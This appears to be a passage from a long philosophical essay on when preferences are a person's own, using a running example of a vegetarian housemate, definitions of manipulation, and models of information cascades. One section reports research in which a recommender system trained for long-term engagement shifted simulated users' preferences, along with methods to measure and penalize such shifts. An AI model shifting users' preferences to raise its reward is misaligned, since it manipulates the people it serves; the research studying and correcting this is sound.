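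This distinction is neater than any of Elster's, and it sorts most versions of Mara sensibly. The Mara who drifted can learn that a year of lentils put her off mince and still dislike the smell just as much, so her aversion passes. The deceived Mara's fails, because the lie about her headaches can explain it only while she believes the lie.

Honest mistakes fail Colburn's test too. Suppose nobody lied to Mara. Her headaches stopped because she moved out of a mouldy bedroom, but she credited her diet. This coincidence also explains her preference only while she misunderstands it, so it is a covert influence by Colburn's definition, even though nobody influenced her. Colburn could accept this, because a person who acts on a mistake may well be less in charge of her life. But a visitor who used the test to look for manipulation would raise many false alarms.

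It is also unclear how the test applies to the patient housemate, who told Mara only true things but kept his pig-farming cousin away from dinner. If she found out, she might be annoyed, ask to meet the cousin, and still believe what the article said about pigs, because the article was good. In that case his influence didn't depend on being hidden, even though he hid it.

### How a person would take the news

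In Christman's test, the deciding factor is Mara's own reaction to her history. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes the original version, under which a person is autonomous relative to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

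Christman let the person judge how her preferences were formed because he doubted that anyone could draw up an objective list of bad processes. For any process on such a list, he argued, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed in that way. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust her is a real example. The hypnotist bypasses her reasoning, but at her request, and the resulting disgust seems to be her own.

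In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele, Christman (1993) admitted two weaknesses in his account. First, what a person would have done if she had reflected may depend on accidents that have nothing to do with autonomy. Second, she can feel differently about a trait than about its origin. For example, she may love playing the piano but hate how a crotchety teacher taught her. As a child she would gladly have resisted practicing scales, yet it would be odd to tell the adult that her love of the piano isn't her own.

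Christman's later version handles the piano case better, because the pianist can condemn her teacher and still count her commitment to the piano as her own. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes this version from Christman's 2009 book, *The Politics of Persons*. It applies to a person's basic organizing values and commitments, so it fits Mara's concern for animals better than her taste for lentils. The person must be able to form effective intentions based on the value and have a general capacity to reflect critically on it. She must also not end up alienated from the value if she were to reflect at length, under a variety of conditions, on an adequate account of how she came to have it. Being alienated would mean feeling and judging that the value has no place in an acceptable story of her life. This imagined reflection must not be constrained by any factor that distorts it.

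Quante objects that "alienation" is ambiguous. If it covers anything short of wholehearted approval, the test is as strict as Frankfurt's wholeheartedness, which Christman wanted to replace because it was too demanding for ordinary people. If it covers only a rejection so severe that the person can no longer present a settled sense of herself to others, almost everybody passes. The test gives no clear verdict if Mara, on hearing what her patient housemate had done, would feel that her vegetarianism was slightly tainted but carry on with it.

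Another difficulty is that Mara would reflect with the attitudes she has now. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, therefore doubts that the later test can distinguish psychological twins such as Ann and Beth. Christman has a partial answer, because the two women would reflect on different histories. If both abhor brainwashing, Beth will reject her past and Ann will not. But neuroscientists who anticipated this would have made Beth grateful for what they did. In 1991 Christman himself raised this objection to a similar proposal by Robert Young, pointing out that severe enough conditioning could make people identify with their desires even after they learned the source. Christman's ban on distorting factors is meant to exclude such cases. But to apply it, we would have to know which influences distort reflection and which merely inform it, and that is close to the question the test was supposed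 to answer.

### Going around a person's judgement

Mele gives more weight to what happened to a person than to how she would feel about it. In his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, he holds that nobody autonomously possesses an attitude that she was compelled to have. As Weimer explains Mele's use of the term, a person is compelled to have an attitude if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. "Practically unable" means that she can't voluntarily bring about the conditions that would let her give the attitude up, and those conditions won't arise by themselves.

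Mele makes two exceptions. The bypassing doesn't count if the person arranged it herself, so the smoker's disgust can still count as her own. An attitude also isn't compelled if the person has, or once had, other attitudes that would support her identifying with it, unless those were both implanted in the same way and impossible to shed. Suppose neuroscientists secretly strengthen a lifelong pacifist's hatred of war until she could never abandon it. They have wronged her, but on this account the hatred can still be hers.

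The condition fits brainwashing well but subtler influence badly. The housemate who lied about headaches gave Mara false information to judge by rather than bypassing her judgement, and she could drop her aversion the day she learned the truth. The patient housemate gave her true information, and she could drop her aversion in that case too. By this condition, then, neither housemate compelled her. That may be right about compulsion, but it leaves the visitor without a complaint against either of them.

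A clean history may also be insufficient for autonomy. Mele describes Alice, a researcher on addiction who decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so that she can study it from the inside. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and that she should stop, but she can't. She developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. To account for such cases, Mele proposed in 1993 that a person autonomously possesses a desire only if she can shed it or doesn't rationally judge it best to shed it. His later account doesn't include this condition, and Weimer points out that without it Alice's craving counts as autonomous, since she chose it.

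Weimer thinks that even Mele's condition is too weak. He imagines another researcher who has enough willpower to quit whenever she judges it best, but whose addiction prevents her from ever considering rationally whether to quit. She meets the condition but is no better off than Alice. Yet a condition that ruled out every attitude a person can't shed would also rule out the convictions of Martin Luther, who reportedly said that he could do no other. Weimer therefore looks at how the person would respond to new evidence. Suppose that on the night before his hearing, somebody had shown Luther good evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the passages he relied on. If Luther could not have taken this in, or could not have given up his convictions even if the evidence persuaded him, we might doubt that he still governed them.

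This seems right, and it means that a preference's history can't settle on its own whether the preference is genuine. The Mara who reasoned her way out of eating meat formed her preference as well as anyone could. But if in ten years she can no longer consider an argument that mussels feel nothing, there will be less reason to call the preference hers, even though she formed it in the same way.

### Preferences that injustice has shaped

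Enoch describes a young woman in a very conservative society, perhaps in South Asia, where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She goes hungry too, and prefers to. In the version most important to the argument, she identifies with this preference completely. She has to count as autonomous by Christman's test, and it isn't obvious that anyone has coerced or manipulated her. Enoch finds it hard to believe that a person becomes more autonomous as her oppression becomes more complete.

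He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions, meaning conditions that violate the person's own rights or entitlements, shaped it "in the appropriate way". This holds even if she endorses the preference, since her endorsement may only show how deeply the oppression has affected her. When she acts on it, she is more like someone being used by others than someone directing her own life. The fox's change of heart passes this test because nobody owed him any grapes. If he had been entitled to grapes within easy reach and someone had taken them away, his change of heart would not have been fully autonomous.

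Enoch adds that autonomy comes in degrees. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it shaped the preference. Even a preference free of unjust influence can be less autonomous because of a false belief or a conflict with higher-order desires. An injustice also reduces a preference's autonomy only if the preference is sensitive to its being an injustice. If a kidnapper locks someone up for years in a room with a piano, and she still loves playing after her release, the love seems to be hers. The kidnapping helped cause it, but the wrongness of the kidnapping has nothing to do with why she likes the piano. Enoch admits that he can't define the appropriate kind of causal connection and relies on us to recognize the inappropriate kind when we see it.

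A person can also make a tainted preference her own later. Enoch suggests she may need to understand what was wrong with its origin and still endorse it.

None of this implies that others may overrule the woman. Enoch distinguishes two values that people call autonomy: non-alienation, which is having one's life go according to one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the final say over it. The woman lacks non-alienation with respect to her hunger, but she still has sovereignty, and anyone who forced her to eat would violate it.

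Enoch accepts that, on a demanding theory of justice, perhaps hardly anyone's preferences would be fully autonomous. He regards this as a worry about politics, not about his theory.

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, objects that injustice can shape a preference without making it less autonomous. In his example, a gay man in a violently homophobic society prides himself on solving his problems alone. He can't end police intimidation alone, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists, and over time he comes to value working with them for its own sake. He would now choose to defeat homophobia with the group even if he could do it by himself. Oppression changed his preference by making the solitary option unavailable, but Pettigrew hesitates to call the man's choices non-autonomous.

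Pettigrew also imagines a society that considers boys too wise to need correction but corrects girls when they are selfish or cruel. The men grow up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. The society is unjust to the women because it denies that they have the moral sense it credits to men, but their decency still seems to be their own.

Enoch could reply that the activist might have come to love collective work in the same way if a flood had forced him to rebuild his street with his neighbours, and that the girls might have turned out just as decent if their parents had corrected them out of fairness. In both cases the injustice looks as incidental as it was in the piano case. The activist also knows exactly what he faced, so he may have knowingly made the preference his own. But this reply depends heavily on the phrase "in the appropriate way", which Enoch doesn't define. If we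 judge whether the connection is appropriate by first asking whether the preference seems autonomous, the criterion doesn't help us decide whether the preference is autonomous.

Pettigrew also objects that Enoch's account may be circular. Imagine a society that offers women only caring roles and offers men roles that reward self-interest. The women become moderately altruistic, the men moderately selfish, and everyone gets what they want. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether the preferences it satisfies are adaptive in the bad way, but on Enoch's account, that depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may be no fact of the matter.

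How much this circularity matters depends on one's theory of justice. Enoch rules out defining the injustice as the damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain. Anyone who thinks it unjust in itself to close careers to people because of their sex can condemn the society without examining anyone's preferences, so their reasoning isn't circular. The problem remains for someone who judges societies only by how well they satisfy the preferences that deserve to count. The self-starving woman is an easier case on either theory, because we can see, without knowing what she prefers, that she is malnourished and that her community treats her as worth less than her sons.

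### How the pressure works

Pettigrew proposes on the Blog of the APA that whether a preference formed under unjust social pressure supports effective consent depends on how the pressure changed the person's mind.

One such mechanism is self-protection. The ornament's owner could have pretended not to want things for herself, but she might have slipped and been punished, so it was safer to stop wanting them. Another is a controlled supply of information. Pettigrew imagines a seriously ill patient who agrees to an operation that may cure or kill. The patient grew up in a society whose schools, novels, films and politicians all taught that only a productive life is worth living, and the illness will soon make work impossible. A surgeon who knew this history might hesitate to operate, even though nobody has threatened the patient and there may be nothing wrong with valuing productivity above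 everything else in one's own life.

Pettigrew contrasts both with attention to the thing itself. Holt, who was pushed into parenthood, came to value raising a child through this kind of attention. Pettigrew compares Holt with M, a woman in an example from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch. M at first thinks her daughter-in-law unpolished and undignified, but after going over her memories more carefully, she comes to see the same behaviour as simple and spontaneous.

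Pettigrew argues that the mechanisms differ in how much room and what resources they leave a person for deciding what to want. The threat of punishment leaves little room. A controlled supply of information may leave room but take away resources, such as other ways of thinking about the question. Forced contact with the object leaves more of both.

This explains the activist better than Enoch's criterion does, since he came to value collective work by doing it. It also gives the clearest objection so far to Mara's patient housemate, who let her make up her own mind only after removing the person most likely to disagree with him. He had much less control over Mara than the patient's whole society had over the patient, because Mara had a phone and a library card, so on this view he impaired her choice only slightly.

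But the mechanisms are harder to separate in real life than in the examples. A society that punishes the childless will probably also surround Holt with stories about the joys of parenthood. When Holt comes to see repetitive games as a way of forming a bond, Holt may have discovered something about the child or picked up the idea from a magazine. The self-starving woman has also closely watched the faces of the people she feeds every evening.

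Pettigrew's proposal also concerns consent, and he grants that the ornament's owner has preferences that are genuinely her own. Someone asking whether a preference is a person's own can use his mechanisms, but also needs to argue that they are relevant to that question.

### Judging what the person prefers

The self-starving woman's preference may be troubling simply because starving is bad for her. Martha Nussbaum assesses preferences partly by comparing what people settle for with a list of things that every human being should have a real opportunity to enjoy, including health, bodily safety and education. Serene Khader, whose reports of women's lives Enoch's example draws on, considers both what a preference is for and how it was formed. On her account, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that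 were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if conditions improved. Khader treats this mainly as a deficit in flourishing, not in autonomy, partly because she doesn't want to imply that oppressed women can't think for themselves.

Enoch gives three reasons against using content to decide whether a preference is autonomous. First, if someone uses unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences are still not fully autonomous. Second, for any content, there is some history that would make the preference autonomous. For example, a woman might go hungry for her husband out of pure love, in a place where nobody expected it of her. Third, our reaction to the original example depends heavily on its patriarchal setting, which suggests that we were responding to the history. Pettigrew supports the second point with Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House",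 an unselfish woman who took the leg if there was chicken and sat in the draught if there was one. If a man from a fair society had developed the same habits after a balanced upbringing, we might think him odd and rather admirable.

These arguments succeed against a test that uses content alone. They are weaker against Khader's test, which already includes history and doesn't claim to measure autonomy. Her test also has a practical advantage, because an aid worker can improve a woman's conditions and see what the woman does. If she starts eating properly once food and respect no longer depend on her going without, that is some evidence about the old preference, though not proof, because new conditions also create new preferences. But the test can't distinguish the versions of Mara, since a diet of lentils is compatible with flourishing however she came to it.

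Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, thinks philosophers have focused on the wrong feature. Dorsey takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive.

The cases in this debate mostly support Dorsey. The activist and the teenager who turned to philosophy both adapted, yet neither seems to have lost control of their lives. The patient facing surgery never had to give up a favourite option that had become unavailable, yet the surgeon has reason to worry. Suppose the self-starving woman's family had instead taught her from infancy that women deserve less food, so that she never wanted an equal share and had nothing to adapt. Her situation would be at least as bad. Something other than adaptation must therefore trouble us, such as the injustice, the hunger or the lesson she learned.

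Enoch's position is closer to this than it may seem, because he holds that only some adaptive preferences lack autonomy and attributes the fault to the injustice. He also thinks adaptation may be a different kind of fault. The fox changes his preference for the wrong kind of reason, since the grapes being out of reach is no evidence about how they taste. If so, adaptation can make the fox's preference irrational without making it any less his own.

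### The tests side by side

To apply most of these tests, the visitor would need to know things that Mara may not know herself. Following Christman's and Colburn's tests, the visitor could tell her how she came by her preference and see how she reacts. But somebody would have to find that out first, and her reaction over dinner would only roughly approximate the undistorted reflection that Christman has in mind.

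In the table, "passes" means only that the test gives no reason to doubt that the preference is the person's own or, for Pettigrew's test, that it can support consent. When Mara is pretending, she has no aversion to meat, so the tests apply to the preference she does have, which is for lentils with her housemates' goodwill over bacon without it. The entries are for a case in which nobody in the house threatened or punished her.

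| Test | Pretending Mara | Trusting Mara | Drifting Mara | Deceived Mara | Reasoning Mara | Self-starving woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: did she adapt, unawares, to a lack of options? | Passes | Passes | Passes if practice changed her palate | Passes | Passes | Fails if she stopped wanting food because she couldn't have it |
| Christman: would undistorted reflection on its history alienate her from it? | Passes if she can live with fibbing | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes, unless her upbringing distorts her reflection |
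| Mele: did someone or something bypass her judgement and leave her unable to shed it? | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails only if her upbringing did both |
| Colburn: does its explanation depend on her not knowing it? | Passes | Passes, unless her housemates secretly copied one another | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails if she adapted without knowing it |
| Enoch: did an injustice to her shape it? | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails to some degree, if the lie violated her rights | Passes | Fails |
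| Pettigrew: did unjust pressure work by threat or by controlling information? | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails to some degree | Passes | Fails if she adopted it to avoid punishment |
| Khader: is it bad for her, and would better conditions change it? | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails if she would eat properly in better conditions |

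## What makes an influence manipulative

The historical tests do not easily explain what Mara's patient housemate did wrong. He told her only true things and left her able to change her mind, yet most people would probably say that he manipulated her. Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation that might explain this judgment, and three cases show how the definitions differ.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk retells a case by Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her how sick with fear her parents will be if she goes. He is open about what he wants, and he thinks she ought to feel guilty for worrying them. She does, and she cancels the trip.

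Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* describes a medical researcher who needs terminally ill volunteers for a drug trial. The researcher truthfully tells them that the new drug often has worse side effects than the standard one but extends life for twice as long. He doesn't mention that this means two months instead of one.

The last case involves a sincere zealot. Suppose one of Mara's housemates, Tobias, believes that eating meat damns the soul. He wants to save her, so he describes hell to her over breakfast as vividly as he can. After a month, she is too frightened to eat bacon.

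### Avoiding reason, or spoiling it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that everyday manipulative tactics rarely bypass reason completely. The common idea that manipulation does so fits subliminal advertising, at least as people imagine it working, but not the cases here. Janice weighs her parents' fear against her holiday, and the volunteers reason sensibly from what the researcher told them. Even Mara, though frightened, is reasoning, because her belief in Tobias's hell gives her a reason to avoid bacon.

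If "bypassing reason" covers any influence that isn't rational, it is too broad a definition of manipulation. Wearing a suit to a job interview doesn't seem manipulative, though it gives the interviewer almost no evidence of how well the applicant will work. Nor does a gruesome advertisement about texting while driving, though it may tell drivers nothing new.

Other philosophers think manipulators use a person's reasoning and impair it. Massimo Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those efforts fall short. This definition fits the drug trial, because the researcher relies on the volunteers to weigh benefits against harms and then withholds the number they need. We can't tell whether it fits Tobias until we know which reasons count, because he thinks he is showing Mara the best reason she will ever have.

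Gorin doubts that manipulation has to make its target's beliefs or reasoning worse. Suppose someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and, to win your trust, spends the time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. Your beliefs during those months are the ones you would have if you were fully informed and rational, but if you later found his diary, you could reasonably say that he had been manipulating you all along. Gorin concludes that a manipulator may offer good reasons, but only by a kind of luck, because he isn't motivated by their being good.

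### Influence that stays hidden

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Colburn's covert-influence test is similar, but it applies to the resulting commitment and not to the influencer. The definition explains the example of the patient housemate well, because Mara could hardly notice the absence of a guest who never came to dinner.

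But Janice knows exactly what her father is doing, and Tobias hides nothing. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, or at least deniable. That reply doesn't cover Mike, or a teenager who nags his parents for a phone. The definition also needs a further condition to exclude innocent cases, such as Klenk's example of a nurse who assists at your operation without your noticing.

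Klenk also objects that, on this definition, a person who sees through the attempt was never manipulated. Whether manipulation occurred then depends on how alert the victim is, and the definition encourages governments to train the public to be watchful rather than restrain manipulators. The first part of this objection seems answerable, since an attempt to manipulate someone can be wrong even if it fails, just as an attempted theft can. The guilt trip is harder to answer because it works even when the victim can see what is happening.

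### Tricks and pressure

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. The researcher draws attention to the phrase "twice as long" and away from how short a time that is. The patient housemate does something similar by keeping the pig farmer away.

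The definition must specify whose ideals count. Noggle chose the influencer's, by analogy with lying, since a person who sincerely says something false isn't lying. On that version, neither Tobias nor Mike manipulates anyone, because Tobias thinks terror is the right response to hell and Mike thinks Janice's guilt is fitting. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, under which Tobias gives Mara a faulty fear if there is no hell, however sincere he is. But a simple version of that standard would also count an honest doctor who relies on an out-of-date textbook as a manipulator.

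The two standards may apply to different questions. Tobias's beliefs matter when we ask whether to blame him, but they matter much less to Mara's state, because she avoids bacon for fear of something that doesn't exist and would do the same if he were a fraud.

Defining manipulation as trickery also leaves out tactics that work by making refusal unpleasant. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who isn't convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. They regard this as manipulation, a form of pressure between persuasion and coercion. Janice's case involves this kind of pressure, but the drug trial doesn't. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way of manipulating people. So Joel Rudinow's definition has two parts, deception and playing on a supposed weakness. It covers more cases than either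 part would alone, but it doesn't explain why both count as manipulation.

Noggle argues in a 2025 book that tricks and pressure both induce mistakes. A trick produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure produces a weak-willed choice, one that goes against the person's better judgement. Janice might be an example, if she still thinks the trip is a good idea and gives in only to stop feeling terrible. A case in Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* fits less well. Carola's husband, a dreadful cook, tells her to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. He has manipulated her, but she may sensibly decide that keeping him safe is worth eating a bad lunch, in which case it is hard to find her mistake.

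### Indifference to reasons

Klenk defines a person as acting manipulatively if he aims to make someone do, think or feel something, but doesn't choose his method in order to reveal reasons to her. Klenk first called this carelessness, but later called it indifference because manipulators can be extremely careful about everything else.

The researcher said "twice as long" because it would fill his trial, so he meets the definition. To apply the definition to other cases, Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, suggests comparing what the influencer did with what he would have done if he had been trying to reveal reasons. Someone who wanted Mara to see the reasons for and against eating meat would have invited the farmer to dinner. This is the most satisfying account so far of what the patient housemate did wrong, and it applies even without a lie or a threat.

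Whether the zealot Tobias is manipulating Mara now depends on why he describes hell to her, and his sincerity doesn't settle that. If he does it because he thinks hell is the reason to give up bacon, he is trying to reveal a reason, though a bad one. If he would gladly switch to flattery if it worked better, he is manipulating her for what he believes is her own good. Mike is equally hard to classify. Klenk counts him as a manipulator, but the parents' fear is arguably a real reason for Janice to stay at home, and Barnhill doesn't say whether Mike mentions it because it is a reason or because it hurts.

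Klenk accepts that his definition is broad. It includes parents who distract a toddler and a cafeteria manager who puts the salad where people will reach for it, and he thinks much of this is permissible. It may be broader than he wants. He agrees that dressing up for an interview doesn't look like manipulation, but an applicant who wears a suit simply because suits work seems to satisfy the definition. Shlomo Cohen instead concludes from such cases that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, only a cluster of typical features, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency, and that influences resemble the clear cases to varying degrees.

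For Mara, the greater difficulty is that Klenk defines manipulative action but acknowledges that he has not defined what it is to be manipulated. One can occur without the other. In one of his examples, a politician wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment, though she doesn't care about it. Suppose a rival gives the same speech and means it. Only the first politician acts manipulatively, but both audiences come to want clean rivers for the same good reasons, and it would be strange to say that only the second audience's wish was its own. So when the visitor learns that a housemate acted manipulatively, she has learned something about the housemate but still has to find out how the action affected Mara.

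### A crowd with no manipulator

A group can change a person's preferences without anyone trying to. Mara's five housemates may each cook lentils because they like them, and she may come to like lentils as a result. Under nearly all of these definitions, this isn't manipulation, because manipulation requires someone with an aim, and Klenk explicitly excludes purely accidental influence.

Some cases lie in between. Klenk describes Taylor, who hates drinking but moves into a fraternity house because it is cheap, and drinks because he feels he has to in order to keep his room. Klenk doesn't mention anyone who set out to make him drink. But he allows that a means of influence can have a function without anyone intending its effects, as when software tests two versions of a web page and automatically keeps whichever sells more. A drinking ritual that survives because it binds members together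 may have a function in the same sense. If so, a custom could be manipulative without a manipulator, though it would be easy to stretch this reasoning to cover every custom.

A manipulator can also exploit people's uncertainty about what others believe. Klenk borrows an example from Krstić and Saville, in which Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. The propagandists knew that these soldiers would recognize the trick, but counted on white soldiers being unsure whether they had. Trust between the units fell, and the army withdrew the African American units, although hardly anyone had believed the promise.

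Mara's preference would be no more her own without a manipulator. Suppose nobody had lied to her about her headaches, and everyone in the house had instead picked up the same false rumour about meat and repeated it sincerely. She would have the same false belief and the same aversion, and she would lose both on learning the truth. Her preference would rest on a falsehood either way, although she would have no liar to resent.

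An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates a similar point, though the encyclopedia uses it for a different argument. On a packed subway train, passengers can't help bumping into one another. Jones uses this as cover to shove a rival for a job out of the door. His shove is wrong and an accidental one wouldn't be, even though either would make the rival late for the interview.

A manipulator does usually add something, because he can watch his target and adapt. If Mara had found the article on pigs dull, her patient housemate could have tried a film. Housemates who merely like lentils wouldn't have noticed that the article bored her.

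### Plum's four histories

In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom uses a four-case argument to challenge the idea that manipulators are special. The argument is about moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame, but the same steps could apply to whether a preference is a person's own.

In each of four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He endorses the desire he acts on, responds to reasons and can revise his values, so he meets the usual conditions for freedom set by compatibilists, who think people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. In the first case, neuroscientists act directly on his brain to make him reason selfishly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly often. In the third, strict training at home and in his community gave him the same habit when he was too young to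 resist. In the fourth, he grows up normally in a world where earlier causes determine everything.

Most people would excuse the first Plum. In all four cases, causes beyond Plum's control determine what he does, and Pereboom finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible in only one of them. He therefore concludes that the fourth Plum isn't responsible either.

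Michael McKenna runs the argument backwards. If the ordinary Plum seems responsible, and no step between the cases makes a difference, perhaps the first Plum is responsible too. Frankfurt's view of Beth leads to a similar conclusion. Neither direction of the argument helps the visitor distinguish some of the Maras from others.

In *Defeating Manipulation Arguments*, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) reply that the cases do differ. They use causal models, in which one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. A causal link is more robust if it holds across more changes in the circumstances, and Deery and Nahmias treat the source of an action as the cause most robustly linked to it. When neuroscientists want White dead and can adjust Plum's reasoning, their intention is more robustly linked to the killing than Plum's own deliberation is. In the ordinary case,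 the distant past also determines the killing, but a small change along the way would break that link. The link between what Plum decides and what he does would survive, so he is the source.

This is why it matters that the patient housemate was ready to try a film. The more alternatives he had in reserve, the less the outcome depended on how Mara responded to any of them. If he had left one article out for her and then lost interest, the outcome would have depended much more on her own judgement.

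The test gives awkward results in other cases. Devoted parents who want their daughter to love music may try the piano, then the cello, then a choir, so they too might be a more robust cause of her love of music than she is. A group can also be a robust cause without planning anything. If one housemate moves out, the others go on cooking, and if the lentils run out, they cook beans. Robustness doesn't require the competing cause to be a person, so a settled custom might displace Mara as the source of her preference more thoroughly than a clumsy manipulator would.

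### What people object to in manipulated agents

Pereboom's argument begins with an intuition about the first Plum, so it matters what produces that intuition. In *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, Chandra Sripada (2012) gave people stories about manipulation and asked how free the agent was, whether he had acted on corrupted information, and whether the act clashed with his "deep self", meaning his fundamental values. Sripada used a statistical model of how these answers depended on one another, and concluded that people called the agent unfree because they thought his information was corrupted and his act clashed with his deep self. If so, the intuition gives little support to Pereboom, whose Plum is supposed to have neither problem.

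Gunnar Björnsson's *Outsourcing the Deep Self* (2016) used the same general approach and reached the opposite conclusion. The effect of manipulation on judgements of responsibility depended largely on the thought that factors outside the agent's control ultimately explained the act. Bad information and conflict with the deep self did not account for most of the effect. Björnsson's data also suggested that people often see an act as foreign to the agent because they already doubt that he is responsible, which would reverse the order on which Sripada's explanation depends.

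Other experiments varied what the manipulator intended. In five studies, Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015) described agents who did something wrong in a situation that a third party had created. People blamed the agent less if the third party had intended the act, but only when the act closely matched the intention. In seven experiments, Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo (2017) found that people judged the agent least responsible when the manipulator bypassed the agent's mental states.

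People therefore seem to judge a planner's influence differently from the influence of circumstances. But these participants were mostly judging freedom and blame, and someone could excuse Mara for a choice while still thinking the preference behind it was hers.

### Where the preference would have gone

A different proposal sets intentions aside and measures how far an influence has moved a preference. It comes from research on AI systems such as recommenders, the programs that choose what people see online. *Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran (2026), gives a simple version:

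influence at time *t* = *d*(*p*(*t*), *b*(*t*))

Here *p*(*t*) is the preference a person can be expected to have at time *t* under the influence, *b*(*t*) is the one expected under some baseline, and *d* is a measure of distance. Kanwal and Tran suggest limiting both the total over time and the size of any single step.

Suppose Mara's liking for meat was 8 out of 10 when she moved into the house and is 2 now. If it would have fallen to 7 anyway, living there lowered it by 5 points, not 6. Comparing her preference with what it would have been otherwise can also detect influence that keeps a preference from changing. If a housemate's efforts kept her from losing her taste for meat, a before-and-after measure would show no change, but this comparison would show a large effect.

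*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tests a version of this on simulated users. The researchers scored the users' choices both by the preferences they had developed and by those they would have developed under a baseline. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the users' new preferences, but −1.09 by the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. When the researchers trained it to do well by the baselines too, the scores were 5.28 and 4.57. So the method can detect and reduce such shifts when the researchers know everyone's true preferences, as they did here because they had programmed the users. They also built the simulation so that shifting preferences would increase engagement.

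Whether an influence counts as manipulative depends on the baseline it is compared with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares a system's effects with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. For a housemate's influence on Mara, the baseline might be Mara living alone, but advertisements, her grandmother's cooking and the café would still have influenced her. Carroll and colleagues considered using a person's initial preferences, which treats every later change as suspect, and settled on random recommendations as an approximation to natural change. Random influences aren't neutral either, since randomly chosen housemates would have their own tastes and most would probably eat meat.

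In Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline, a user can see all the available content and has full control over how her preferences change. This baseline avoids treating one set of influences as neutral, but it requires a view about what full control is, and the accounts of autonomy disagree about that.

Even a perfect baseline would measure only the amount of influence, not its kind. An honest argument and a lie might each move Mara by 5 points. If a second housemate had been ready to tell her the same lie, the first housemate's lie would score zero, because she would have moved just as far without it.

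Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing a system against a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's existing path already contains harm, such as addiction or discrimination. For example, if the baseline for the self-starving woman is her life as it would have gone on, her hunger counts as natural and the aid worker who persuades her to eat counts as the influence.

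## Economic models of herding

Mara's five housemates may have given up meat one after another without anyone trying to persuade them. Economists have studied what happens when each person in such a sequence treats the earlier choices as evidence. Abhijit Banerjee published one model in 1992, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents another, developed independently. In both models, sensible people who all want the same thing can end up ignoring their own information and making the same mistake.

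### How a cascade starts

Suppose every housemate cares only about choosing the healthier diet. Option A is giving up meat and option B is keeping it, and each is initially equally likely to be healthier. Each person has one piece of private evidence, such as a book or a month's trial, which points to the healthier diet with probability 2/3. They choose in turn, and each sees what the earlier people chose but not the evidence they had. Anyone who finds the two options equally likely to be healthier follows their own evidence.

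The first housemate does what her evidence favours, so if she chooses A, the others can infer that it favoured A. That makes the odds 2 to 1 for A. If the second housemate's evidence favours B, it cancels the first's, and he chooses B. So if he chooses A, his evidence must have favoured A too, and the odds rise to 4 to 1. If the third housemate's evidence then favours B, it halves the odds to 2 to 1, which still gives A a probability of 2/3, so she copies the others. She would have chosen A whatever her evidence was, so the fourth housemate learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same decision she did, and so does everyone after him. This pattern, called an information cascade, continues however many housemates there are.

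To see how often the cascade is wrong, suppose that A is healthier. The first two people both have correct evidence with probability 4/9 and both have misleading evidence with probability 1/9. Otherwise their evidence cancels and the next two people start afresh. Wrong cascades are therefore a quarter as common as right ones, and the house ends up wrong one time in five. Someone deciding alone would be wrong one time in three, so copying helps, but a thousand people who pooled their evidence would almost never be wrong. The error rate depends on how people break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that they toss a coin, which raises the rate in this example to two in seven, because the second person sometimes copies the first despite having contrary evidence.

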